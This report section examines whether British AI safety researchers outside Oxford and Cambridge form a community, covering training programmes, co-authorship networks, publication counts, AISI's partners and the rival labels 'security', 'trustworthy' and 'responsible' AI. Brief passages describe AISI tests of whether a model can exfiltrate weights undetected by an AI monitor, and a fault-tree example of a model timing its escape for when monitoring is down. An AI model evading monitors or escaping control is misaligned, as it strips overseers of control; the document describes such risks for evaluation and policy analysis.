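| Impact Research Groups | 7 weeks in the autumn term | Not stated | Mentored research project | Most participants are students |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Not stated | Engineering training | Not stated |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full-time | Stipend of £6,000–8,000, plus £2,000 for accommodation | Research with a mentor | Not stated |
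| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time | Stipend of £11,000 | Writing a paper in a team | Supply some supervisors |
| Birmingham summer programme | 8 weeks | Students pay fees; scholarships of up to £5,000 | Research project in AI safety and security | Birmingham runs it |

Universities take part in the London programmes mainly through individuals. LASR has tended to use supervisors from Google DeepMind, AISI and "top UK universities", and its winter 2026 supervisors included Robert Kirk of AISI. LISA has given desks to researchers affiliated with Imperial, Edinburgh, Oxford, Cambridge and Mila in Montréal. A doctoral student from Edinburgh who works at LISA could meet people from Imperial every day, which few of the AISI grants would have made possible, but could meet people from Oxford and Montréal just as easily.

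The dates of these programmes make them hard to combine with a degree. LASR's summer 2026 programme ran from 20 July to 16 October, so a student taking part would have missed the start of the autumn term at most British universities. The organisers were looking for people who hoped to join a technical safety team within a year. Prospective doctoral students could also benefit, but LASR prepares people more for a job than for an academic career.

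Birmingham's programme is a more promising way to keep students in academia, because they work alongside university researchers who might later supervise their doctorates. But students normally have to pay, whereas LASR pays its participants. Doctoral students also have events such as the Safe and Trusted AI Summer School, held at Imperial in July 2025. The STAI CDT reports that it had more than 60 participants from Britain and abroad.

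### Where members go

LASR reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, at organisations including AISI, Apollo Research, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving. Some are doing safety research in doctoral programmes. About 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months, and its alumni have joined AISI and Google DeepMind. LISA's residents have found jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and "various leading universities".

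These results are impressive, but they probably owe a lot to selection. LASR interviews applicants, tests their skills and looks for people who already want a job in the field, so many of those it accepts might have found one anyway. The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The percentages also combine universities with other employers, so they don't show how many alumni start doctorates at British universities, which matters a great deal for an academic community.

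Student groups publish much less. Durham's organisers report that members have published at leading AI and law conferences, taken part in MATS and gone on to study AI ethics at Cambridge, the only university they name as a destination. If Durham regularly sent its keenest students there, the group would be recruiting for Oxbridge, but one example doesn't show that it does.

American groups give a rough idea of what is possible. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, reports that at least 15 members found safety jobs or similar positions in one academic year, and calls this an outlier. No British group outside Oxbridge seems to have published a comparable count. Many people who start a course don't finish it, and the completion rate in earlier rounds of AI Safety Collab was 63%.

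Supporters of student groups often cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks. According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. This is good evidence that many people in the field once belonged to such a group, but much weaker evidence that joining one leads to a career, because the researchers surveyed only people already in the field.

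Suppose 1,000 students take an introductory course and 20 of them end up working on catastrophic risks, along with 10 people who never joined a group. If all 20 credit their group, two-thirds of the 30 people surveyed will report that a group influenced them. The results will leave out the other 980 students and won't show how many of the 20 would have entered the field without the course. The actual survey also wasn't about British universities or whether people stayed in academia.

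For a time, at least one student group at Imperial directly influenced what the university taught. In 2022 Francis Rhys Ward, then a doctoral student there, directed an effective altruism group whose weekly AI safety discussions attracted 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing and AI. He also lectured on long-term AI risk in the university's AI ethics module. He now works at a non-profit.

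## Co-authorship: who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is better evidence of collaboration than a shared London office, because two people who publish a paper together have almost certainly worked together. Researchers usually test for a community by choosing a set of papers and drawing a co-authorship network, in which each author is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. They then label the authors, for example by university or subject, and measure homophily, the share of lines that join two people with the same label.

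High homophily can arise by chance, because members of a large group will often write with one another even if they pick co-authors at random. Suppose 90% of the authors in a network work in the United States. With random pairing, 81% of links would join two people in the US (0.9 × 0.9) and another 1% would join two people elsewhere (0.1 × 0.1). Homophily would be 82% even if nobody preferred colleagues in the same country.

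Network researchers therefore compare the real figure with a null model, a version of the network in which the labels are unrelated to the links. One common null model keeps every link in place and shuffles the labels among the authors at random. Doing this 1,000 times gives 1,000 homophily figures produced by chance alone. If the real figure is higher than nearly all of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. Another null model keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they link to, which helps show how much of a result comes from a few very prolific authors.

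Nobody seems to have run this test on British safety researchers, but two researchers at American universities have used it to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

### The network of safety and ethics researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) starts with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in the ethics, fairness or security of AI. Roytburg and Miller kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

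A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 with keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller scored authors based on their papers, then removed everyone with only one paper from the author network, leaving 4,564 people.

In this network, 83.1% of links join two safety authors or two ethics authors. That share is 73.5% among links that involve a safety author and 68.2% among links that involve an ethics author. These percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 links join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. With that mix of links, random pairing would put about 51% of links within the same group, so 83.1% is well above chance. Roytburg and Miller report that the result is statistically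 significant under both null models, but not how much homophily the shuffled networks had.

Part of the gap probably comes from how they labelled authors, though. An author's label depends on the author's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to get the same label whether or not they prefer to work with their own side. Someone who has published only on safety can't have written a paper with someone who has published only on ethics, since the joint paper would have given at least one of them a mixed record. The links across the divide must therefore involve people with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, which makes the real figure look more surprising than it is.

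Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a handful of people. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of "all bridging connections" to 5% of papers, but the matching figures in their results are for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration is therefore unrelated to the division between safety and ethics, and arises because a few prolific authors connect everyone else, as they probably would in a network of chemists.

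Chain lengths are some evidence of a real but modest divide. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

The study has other limits that would matter a lot in Britain. Its ethics list includes "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI", while its safety list includes "formal verification" and "explainability". A British engineer whose abstract borrowed the phrase "responsible and trustworthy AI" from UKRI, a funder, could therefore be counted on the ethics side. The study also leaves out journals and the specialist meetings where safety engineers, lawyers and many of ARIA's mathematicians are likely to publish. Finally, it excludes anyone with only one paper, which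 removes most newcomers. In a British community that is only about three years old, a large share of the members could be doctoral students with one paper each.

Preprints are missing too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sampled 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4% as disengaged. This fits the picture of two separate fields, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because most technical papers have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field. A paper on detecting deception in language models can be useful to an ethicist without mentioning ethics.

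Neither study sorted authors by country, so both are only indirect evidence about Britain. If British researchers follow the same co-authorship patterns as everyone else in these networks, the evidence somewhat favours several communities divided by subject. A test that sorted authors by university would also avoid the labelling problem, because an author's employer doesn't depend on who their co-authors are.

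### An example with invented numbers

This example uses made-up numbers for a world with 1,010 safety authors. A hundred of them work at British universities outside Oxbridge, ten at each of ten universities. Fifty work at Oxford or Cambridge, 50 at AISI or a London lab, and 810 abroad. Each of the hundred has ten co-authors at other institutions, for a total of 1,000, where a link between an author at Bristol and one at York counts twice, once for each author. The example ignores co-authors at the same university because papers written within one department are little evidence of a wider community.

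Each of the hundred has 1,000 possible co-authors at other institutions, and 90 of them belong to the same group. If everyone chose co-authors at random, the internal share would be 9%. The table compares this with three results that a real study might find.

| Where the co-authors work | Expected by chance | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another UK university outside Oxbridge | 90 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
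| Oxford or Cambridge | 50 | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| AISI or a London lab | 50 | 60 | 50 | 150 |
| Abroad | 810 | 480 | 790 | 350 |
| **Internal share** | **9%** | **40%** | **10%** | **30%** |

In Result A, the hundred write with one another more than four times as often as chance predicts, and with people at Oxford and Cambridge only slightly more often than chance. A distinct community would show this pattern. Result B is so close to chance that shuffling the labels would often produce it. In that case, the hundred would be the British part of an international field, and where they worked would have little to do with whom they wrote with.

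Result C would not show the separate community that this report is looking for. The internal share of 30% is far above chance and, taken alone, might suggest a community outside Oxbridge. But the hundred write with Oxford and Cambridge four times as often as chance predicts, an even stronger preference than the one they have for each other. They would belong to a coherent British community that includes Oxbridge, AISI and the labs, and that community could still be a close-knit part of the international field.

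Result A would need a further check, because several separate communities could produce the same totals. Suppose a third of the hundred study language models, a third certify the safety of machines and a third study AI's effects on society. If subject made no difference, about 130 of the 400 internal co-authors would share a subject with the author they wrote with. If the number were 380, there would be three British communities with hardly any contact between them. The internal share would be 40% in either case, so a study of British researchers has to label people by subject as well as by employer.

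Even the 9% is probably too low a baseline, because people in every field write with colleagues who live nearby, speak the same language and can apply for the same grants. A fairer comparison would be with British machine-learning researchers who don't work on safety. If they also had an internal share of 40%, safety researchers would be no more of a community than other machine-learning researchers in Britain.

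### How many safety papers Britain publishes

Publication counts help to show whether there are enough researchers outside Oxford and Cambridge to form a community, though they don't show who works with whom. The most useful counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *AI safety* has 2,471 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a British organisation, about 4% of the world total. Only the United States (11,829), China (6,772) and Germany (2,588) have more. Britain publishes about as much per person as the US, and ranks third for highly cited articles, with 313.

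No British university is in ETO's top ten organisations, either for all safety articles or for highly cited ones. An earlier edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023 and included Oxford in the top ten for highly cited work, but no British university outside Oxbridge.

Microsoft is tenth in the ranking for all articles with 326, so Oxford and Cambridge can have at most 326 each. At least 1,819 of the 2,471 British articles, or 74%, therefore have no author at either university, provided that ETO identifies organisations as reliably as it identifies countries. The same calculation for highly cited articles, where tenth place has 73, gives at least 167 out of 313, or just over half. Some of these articles will have come from companies, hospitals or government bodies, but most probably came from universities.

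That is good evidence that most British research on AI safety in the wide sense happens outside Oxford and Cambridge. It is much weaker evidence about the narrow sense, because ETO uses "a very broad definition" of safety that also includes security and related concerns. The counts are estimates, because a machine-learning model picks out the articles and sometimes makes mistakes. A large number of articles also doesn't imply a community, since the 1,819 articles could come from hundreds of small teams that have never met.

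The counts also depend on how one divides credit. An article with one author at UCL and nine at Stanford counts fully for Britain in ETO's figures. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead splits each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so UCL would get a tenth. By this method, leading universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and leading AI companies produced 255. Companies produced more than a third of that total, so a British study that left out the London labs would miss many of the academics' likely co-authors.

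### Whom AISI writes with

AISI's papers are a convenient place to look for its university partners. One of the most prominent papers is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in December 2025. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

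Five of the paper's ten authors work at AISI, and two of those five also have posts at Oxford. Another is at Oxford, two are at MIT and one is at Stanford. The only author at a British university outside Oxbridge is Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics (LSE), so none of the paper's 45 co-authorship links joins two such universities.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the elite debaters did. The eight authors come from AISI, Oxford, Stanford and LSE, and Tappin is again the only one at a British university outside Oxbridge. Six of the eight also worked on the earlier study, so the two papers are evidence about a single team.

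AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on an October 2025 study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. The Turing's researchers often also hold university posts, so this may be a link to a university outside Oxbridge that appears under the Turing's name.

AISI's joint projects with Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford can also lead to conference papers. The Berkeley project is about reducing deception, and the other two are about making models forget things they have learned. LSE is the only British university outside Oxbridge that clearly appears in these papers and projects, and it isn't one of the seven that people usually mention when discussing British safety research.

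These examples fit the second answer best, since AISI's academic partners seem to be Oxford and a few American universities. But they are weak evidence, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help much. The persuasion study is easy to find because it was in *Science*, and AISI presumably picked its other examples to impress potential collaborators. Every academic in the sample was also selected through a link to AISI, so it can't include a paper that researchers at Imperial and Edinburgh wrote without AISI, which is the kind of paper that would count in favour of a community outside Oxbridge. Any papers that Robert Kirk or Asa Cooper Stickland have written at AISI with people from UCL or Edinburgh would also be relevant, but the sample includes none.

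A list that AISI didn't choose itself would be better. AISI (2025) presented ten papers at NeurIPS that year, and it had less control over the selection because the conference decides which papers to accept. But ten is a small number, and these papers would only show AISI's partners. A study of the whole community would have to start with the universities and collect everything their safety researchers had published.

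### Finding out where authors work

Collecting the papers may be easier than working out where their authors worked. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) point out in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* that publication databases often omit AI conference papers or the authors' affiliations, so they used software to read the affiliations directly from 20,549 conference papers. The software found 25,581 variants of institution names, and a second program matched 22,408 of these to 2,648 institutions. Where automatic methods disagreed about whether an institution was academic or industrial, four people checked by hand, which took about 35 hours. British safety research is a much smaller subject, so one or two people could probably do the same for it in a few weeks.

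Anyone running this analysis would need a rule for people with two employers. Christopher Summerfield, a senior author on the *Science* study, works at both Oxford and AISI. If he counts only as AISI staff, Tappin has one fewer link to Oxbridge and one more to the government. The same problem would arise with Tim Rocktäschel, who is at both UCL and Google DeepMind, and with many of the other people who connect universities to the labs. The simplest solution is to run the analysis twice, once with each employer, and see whether the answer changes.

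Very large author lists can also distort the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), for which AISI supplies part of the secretariat, has 23 senior advisers, including Nick Jennings of Loughborough, John McDermid of York, Gopal Ramchurn of Responsible AI UK and Helen Margetts of Oxford. British academics outside Oxbridge are much better represented here than among AISI's co-authors or the Alignment Project's advisers. Advising on a report is different from writing it, but Roytburg and Miller's reference for the January 2025 edition lists the advisers among 96 authors. An automated analysis of this list would draw 4,560 links from a single document, and would record Jennings, McDermid and Ramchurn as close collaborators even if they had never discussed a draft.

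One remedy is to give each link less weight when a paper has more authors. If each author divides one unit of credit per paper equally among their co-authors, the link between two people who wrote a paper together has a weight of 1, and each link from the 96-person report has a weight of 1/95. A lecturer at Bristol and a lecturer at York who wrote one two-person paper would then count as more closely connected than any two people whose only joint paper was that report.

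## What researchers and funders call the work: security, trustworthiness, responsibility

The names researchers use for their work are some evidence of whether they think they belong to the same field, even if they have never written a paper together. In Britain, there are at least three alternatives to "AI safety". The government's own institute now has "security" in its name. UKRI has put £33 million into research on "trustworthy autonomous systems" and £31 million into "responsible AI", and Southampton has led the main organisation for each.

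### Security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on freedom of speech or on bias, which Kyle left to other parts of the department. They ran a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a programme on AI assurance. Kyle also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office.

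Kyle said that little else was new. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's (2025) written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, described the staff's priorities as ones "they have always focussed on".

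This is only partly right, because bias was officially part of the institute's original job, even if its staff spent little time on it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination in the remit, and suggested research on ways to find bias in training data. The table compares that remit with the research agenda AISI published under its new name.

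| Subject | Remit in November 2023 | Agenda under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, and chemical or biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Not a separate subject | Has its own team |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, as "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included, as "human influence" |
| Effects on society and its institutions | Included | Included, as "societal resilience" |
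| Biased outputs and discrimination | Included | Left out |

Loss of control remained a concern after the change. Kyle ended his letter by warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes research on one such risk, a model that copies itself across the internet. This is safety research in the narrow sense, despite the institute's name. Its staff divide the ability into smaller skills and have built 50 tasks to test them. In one task, the model has a legitimate job to do, and the researchers test whether it can also smuggle out a model's weights without a second AI system detecting it.

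Some critics objected more to the dropped focus on bias than to the new name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Kyle could reply that his department had only moved the work on bias elsewhere. But a researcher on algorithmic discrimination at Leeds or Glasgow could no longer assume that the country's best-funded AI institute was interested in their work.

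The government's choice of partners may matter more to universities than its list of risks. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to build on existing British research into AI's effects on society, and named the Alan Turing Institute, Responsible AI UK and Bridging Responsible AI Divides. When the AI Security Institute introduced its later agenda, it mentioned academia in general but named only the National Cyber Security Centre, a defence laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners. It also keeps some of its methods secret because they are sensitive. Academics build on one another's work mainly by reading it, so secrecy could weaken the institute's ties with universities even where both study the same problem.

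By late 2026 ministers and officials were using "safety" again. When Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair in September, she also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and the Cabinet Office described her new work as advice on "AI safety and security".

Two months later, on 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, mostly about loss of control. They told him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*,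 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and AISI will publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other governments. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cites £500 million of new money for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This probably includes the £120 million for AISI. None of these plans mentions universities. Universities could benefit from AISI's larger budget, but its staff will have more to do for foreign governments and may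 have less time for academics.

### Trustworthiness

UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme started in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It grew out of EPSRC's Big Ideas scheme and covered machines and software that act with little or no human control, such as driverless cars, drones and robots. The programme had £33 million, of which £12 million went to a central hub at Southampton, with King's and Nottingham as partners, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). Six research groups, called nodes, worked with the hub. Shane Windsor of Bristol led the node on how autonomous systems function, and Lancaster had one on security.

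The programme is unusually relevant because its funder aimed to create a community. In *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, UKRI promised to "build a coordinated multidisciplinary UK research and innovation community" around the subject. The hub's three universities are all outside Oxbridge, as are Bristol and Lancaster. Neither AISI's grants nor ARIA's had a comparable aim.

The programme used "trustworthy" to mean both that a system passed objective tests, such as certification, and that the public was willing to accept it. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page from one of the groups involved, compares autonomous systems with genetically modified crops and fracking, which many people opposed. An engineer might work on the first meaning by proving that a delivery robot will stop for pedestrians, and a sociologist might work on the second by asking why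 people kick the robot. The community therefore included many kinds of researcher, but it formed around machines that most language-model researchers never study.

York has an older version of the same idea. According to Seatrade Maritime, the university already had 30 years of research and training in the safety of robots and autonomous systems when John McDermid began leading a £12 million programme on the subject. The university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation funded the programme, which ran from 2018 to 2023 and supported 26 demonstration projects around the world (University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*). Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, is a £10 million partnership between the same two organisations.

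York's engineers specialise in assurance, which means producing evidence that a system is safe enough to use. AISI uses some assurance methods to study loss of control, including fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. Suppose a model can escape from a laboratory only if it obtains its own weights and the monitoring system misses the transfer. If the chances of these two failures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, and they are independent, the chance of an escape is 1 in 5,000.

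A model that deliberately waited until the monitoring was down would break the assumption of independence. The true chance could then be close to 1 in 100, fifty times higher. Safety engineers have long known that a single cause, such as a flood, can disable both a main pump and its backup, but a flood's timing isn't deliberate. AISI also uses system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions between the parts of a system even when no part has broken. It is better suited to this problem, though an engineer still has to think of the interaction first. Both methods originated in the United States, so York's tradition belongs to an international field just as much as alignment does.

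McDermid and his York colleague Ibrahim Habli have asked directly whether their field and AI safety are the same. In an article for fellow safety engineers, Habli and McDermid (2024), *AI Safety: Navigating the Expanding Landscape of Potential Harms*, they explain that engineers used to worry mainly about physical accidents, and later added psychological and environmental harm. AI has brought pressure to add discrimination, misinformation and damage to institutions as well. They use six imaginary cases to compare different limits for the field:

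- a driverless car that misreads stop signs and crashes
- a health screening system that works less well for patients with dark skin
- a medical tool that weakens trust in doctors' judgement
- a system that spreads fake news and erodes confidence in regulators
- a sentencing system that makes racially biased recommendations
- AI-written posts that undermine confidence in an election

| Scope of AI safety | Harms that count | Cases covered |
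|---|---|---|
| Broad | All ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms | All six |
| Traditional | Physical and psychological harm to people, and damage to property or the environment | The car |
| Refined | Also wider problems, such as bias, where the final harm is physical, psychological or environmental | The car and the screening system |
| Direct causation | Also wider problems that directly cause such harm | The above and the medical tool |
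| Comprehensive | Also wider problems that contribute to such harm indirectly | The above and the fake news, and perhaps the last two |

Habli and McDermid prefer the comprehensive scope because they think the broad one might overwhelm engineers' existing methods and the traditional one ignores too much. None of their six cases involves a weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system that evades human control, although they were writing in 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. They probably knew of such risks, since McDermid had reviewed the government's paper on the dangers of frontier AI, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. York's engineers can include severe risks without changing their definitions. A model that escaped and disabled a hospital, for example, would count under all five scopes because patients would be physically hurt.

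People who work on those risks can learn from York's tradition. Habli and McDermid discuss Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit and killed in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified her, and by the time it predicted a collision it could no longer avoid one. Investigators named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and this could happen just as easily to someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day.

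The two engineers leave open whether safety engineering will expand or a new profession called "AI Safety" will replace the current divisions. Either way, they want students with a broader education. York's doctoral centre, SAINTS, aims to train 60 students in subjects that include AI, safety science, philosophy and law. Its formal title refers to the "lifelong safety assurance" of autonomous systems, but Habli and McDermid call it a centre for doctoral training in AI safety, so at least some of York's engineers are evidently happy to use the newer name.

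### Responsibility

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a five-year programme that pays for research, training and advice to government. UKRI funds it through its Technology Missions Fund. Southampton leads it, and the other members are King's, UCL, Nottingham, Glasgow, Swansea, Queen's University Belfast and Cambridge, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. Seven of the eight universities are outside Oxbridge, and the programme has members in all four UK nations.

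Its project on AI in criminal justice, PROBabLE Futures, is typical. Marion Oswald leads a team that follows the output of systems such as facial recognition from the police to the courts and probation. They worry that an uncertain result can look more certain as it passes from one office to the next. Suppose the police compare a suspect's photograph with 10,000 other people's faces, using software that wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 comparisons. They should expect about ten false matches. If the suspect's own picture is also in the database and the software finds it, each match has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. A jury told only that the system found a match could convict the wrong person.

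These invented numbers illustrate a harm that falls under AI safety only in the wide sense, because the software does what its makers intended and nobody loses control of it. The team's legal and statistical knowledge could still be useful for severe risks, because AISI's warnings about advanced models also start as uncertain test results, and ministers may hear them only as a sentence in a briefing.

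RAi UK (2025) reports more than 150 researchers in its projects and 157 publications. In September 2025 it organised the UK AI Research Symposium at Northumbria University with two of the EPSRC hubs. About 340 researchers from 59 institutions attended, half of them students or postdoctoral researchers. The symposium was the first event to bring UKRI-funded AI researchers together, and few other British events offer such good evidence that these academics can form a national community. But it was not about safety. Its main themes included AI that serves citizens, law enforcement, education and the environment.

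"Responsible AI" can also cover almost anything. Sana Khareghani, a professor at King's who leads RAi UK's policy work, calls it "all encompassing". This opens the programme to many kinds of researchers, but those who share only the label may have little to discuss. Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University, who became RAi UK's research chair in 2025, wants the programme to contribute more to "dependable and trusted AI engineering", a phrase York could also use to describe its own work.

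### Do new names change the research?

If researchers simply rename what they were already doing, the differences between the three names don't matter much. Three organisations have changed their names or moved to a new programme, which allows a rough comparison of their work before and after the change.

York's work seems to have changed least. In 2019, its programme on robotics and autonomous systems gave £1.2 million to five projects in areas such as driverless cars, social care and manufacturing (University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence* (2019)). The successor centre now describes its subject as "the intersection of AI and safety", but its engineers still work with transport and industry. Its news from spring 2024 includes a workshop on self-steering ships and McDermid's appointment as an expert for the Department for Transport (University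 of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page).

Southampton's case is more mixed. Gopal Ramchurn led the TAS Hub and now runs RAi UK, and King's and Nottingham were partners in both. Kate Devlin of King's worked on the hub's creative programme, which put robots into works of art, and now leads RAi UK's creative and outreach work. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) included an app that plans routes for electric cars and a Lancaster project that combined both labels in its title, "Towards Resource Responsible Trustworthy Autonomous Systems".

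The 28 projects in RAi UK's portfolio include one on robots in public places and another that still has "TAS Hub" in its title. Many others have moved away from machines to AI-generated music, speech recognition for neglected languages, mental health and teaching. No title mentions alignment, weapons or loss of control, though it is hard to tell what the projects called REACT and TRAIS are about. ChatGPT appeared between the two programmes and would have made generative AI more attractive to researchers whatever the new programme was called, so the new name probably isn't the main cause of the change.

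AISI's calls for proposals moved closer to safety in the narrow sense after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. While it was still the AI Safety Institute, it launched the Systemic AI Safety Grants, whose winners study courts, investment advice and driverless cars, among other things. After it became the AI Security Institute, it launched the Challenge Fund, which covers problems such as how to protect a model's safeguards, and then the Alignment Project.

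These comparisons suggest that the names reflect politics and funding more than they influence what researchers study. But they can't rule out effects on people who never applied, since a philosopher put off by the word "security", for example, would not appear in a list of projects. A better test would be to ask a few hundred British researchers which names they use for their own work and whom they consider colleagues.

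Individual researchers also move between these labels more easily than organisations do. Mackenzie Jorgensen, who studied "supposedly fair" classification systems at the Safe and Trusted AI centre, seems to be the Dr M. Jorgensen who helped write PROBabLE Futures' evidence to Parliament in 2025. If so, she moved from "safe and trusted" to "responsible" AI while still studying how automated decisions can treat people unfairly.

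### The dispute over severe risks

Some people who worry about severe risks think these broader names do damage. They argue that a limited number of researchers have the skills to work on controlling advanced AI, and that funders draw them away with money for more familiar problems. A minister can also cite £31 million for responsible AI as proof that the government takes safety seriously, even if none of it pays for alignment. The strongest recent support for this view comes from AISI's directors. If current techniques may fail on more capable systems, and companies are already using AI to build those systems, a five-year programme on music and schools looks like a poor use of scarce talent.

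Among senior academics outside Oxbridge, Habli and McDermid come closest to this argument when they warn about the broad scope. They too think that a field that tries to prevent every harm may lose the ability to prevent any of them well. But they are most concerned that crashes, injuries and pollution will be neglected, and many alignment researchers would also consider these a distraction.

Academics on the other side can answer that their work came first. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, York had decades of experience in making dangerous machines safe, and the TAS programme had been running for three years. On this view, researchers in the newer field of "AI safety" have taken a general word and used it for a small set of risks, some of which may never happen. Present harms also affect people who have little say in how companies build AI. Caitlin Bentley of King's, who helps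 to run RAi UK's training, wants governments to give people more collective power over the technology. Gabrielle Samuel, also at King's, thinks the AI "arms race" is causing social and environmental harm, and that a "capitalist agenda" hides this harm.

*King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India* (Keating, 2026) quotes eight academics, including Bentley and Samuel. The others raised subjects such as energy use, inequality and the future of professional work. None mentioned weapons or loss of control. The university's communications staff chose whom to quote, and King's also employs people who work on technical AI safety, so the article is weak evidence of what its academics think overall. It does suggest that King's doesn't put severe risks first when it wants to present itself as a leader in AI.

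One of the eight, a professor of marketing named Oguz Acar, came close to the subject when he complained that people are getting better at building models that can do things, but not as quickly at knowing "what they should do, or who decides". His remark combines a question alignment researchers might ask, about what models should do, with one that scholars of responsible AI might ask, about who decides.

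The claim to be older and larger is mostly correct, but that doesn't show which risks deserve more attention. Methods for certifying a driverless car have a long record because engineers can test the car on a road, count the failures and improve it. Nobody can safely do the same with a system that might escape human control. People worried about severe risks can therefore accept that York was first and still doubt that its methods will be enough.

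The complaint about money is weaker than it looks. RAi UK's £31 million comes to about £6 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's £66 million. The balance is different inside universities, where the TAS and RAi UK programmes together received £64 million, while the whole Alignment Project has £27 million to share among eight countries. But without the two programmes, most of that £64 million would still not have gone to alignment. UKRI committed the TAS money in 2020, when few British politicians had heard of alignment.

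The same is true of many of the people. Oswald specialises in policing and the law, and Nick Bryan-Kinns of the University of the Arts London, who leads RAi UK's music project, would be unlikely to join a team studying deceptive language models. The two sets of academics rarely compete for the same job, which may also help explain the modest gap between safety and ethics authors in co-authorship networks. Competition is more plausible for computer scientists who could work in either field, and especially for new doctoral students. The training that comes with York's 60 places will affect those students' skills for much longer than the name on a grant will.
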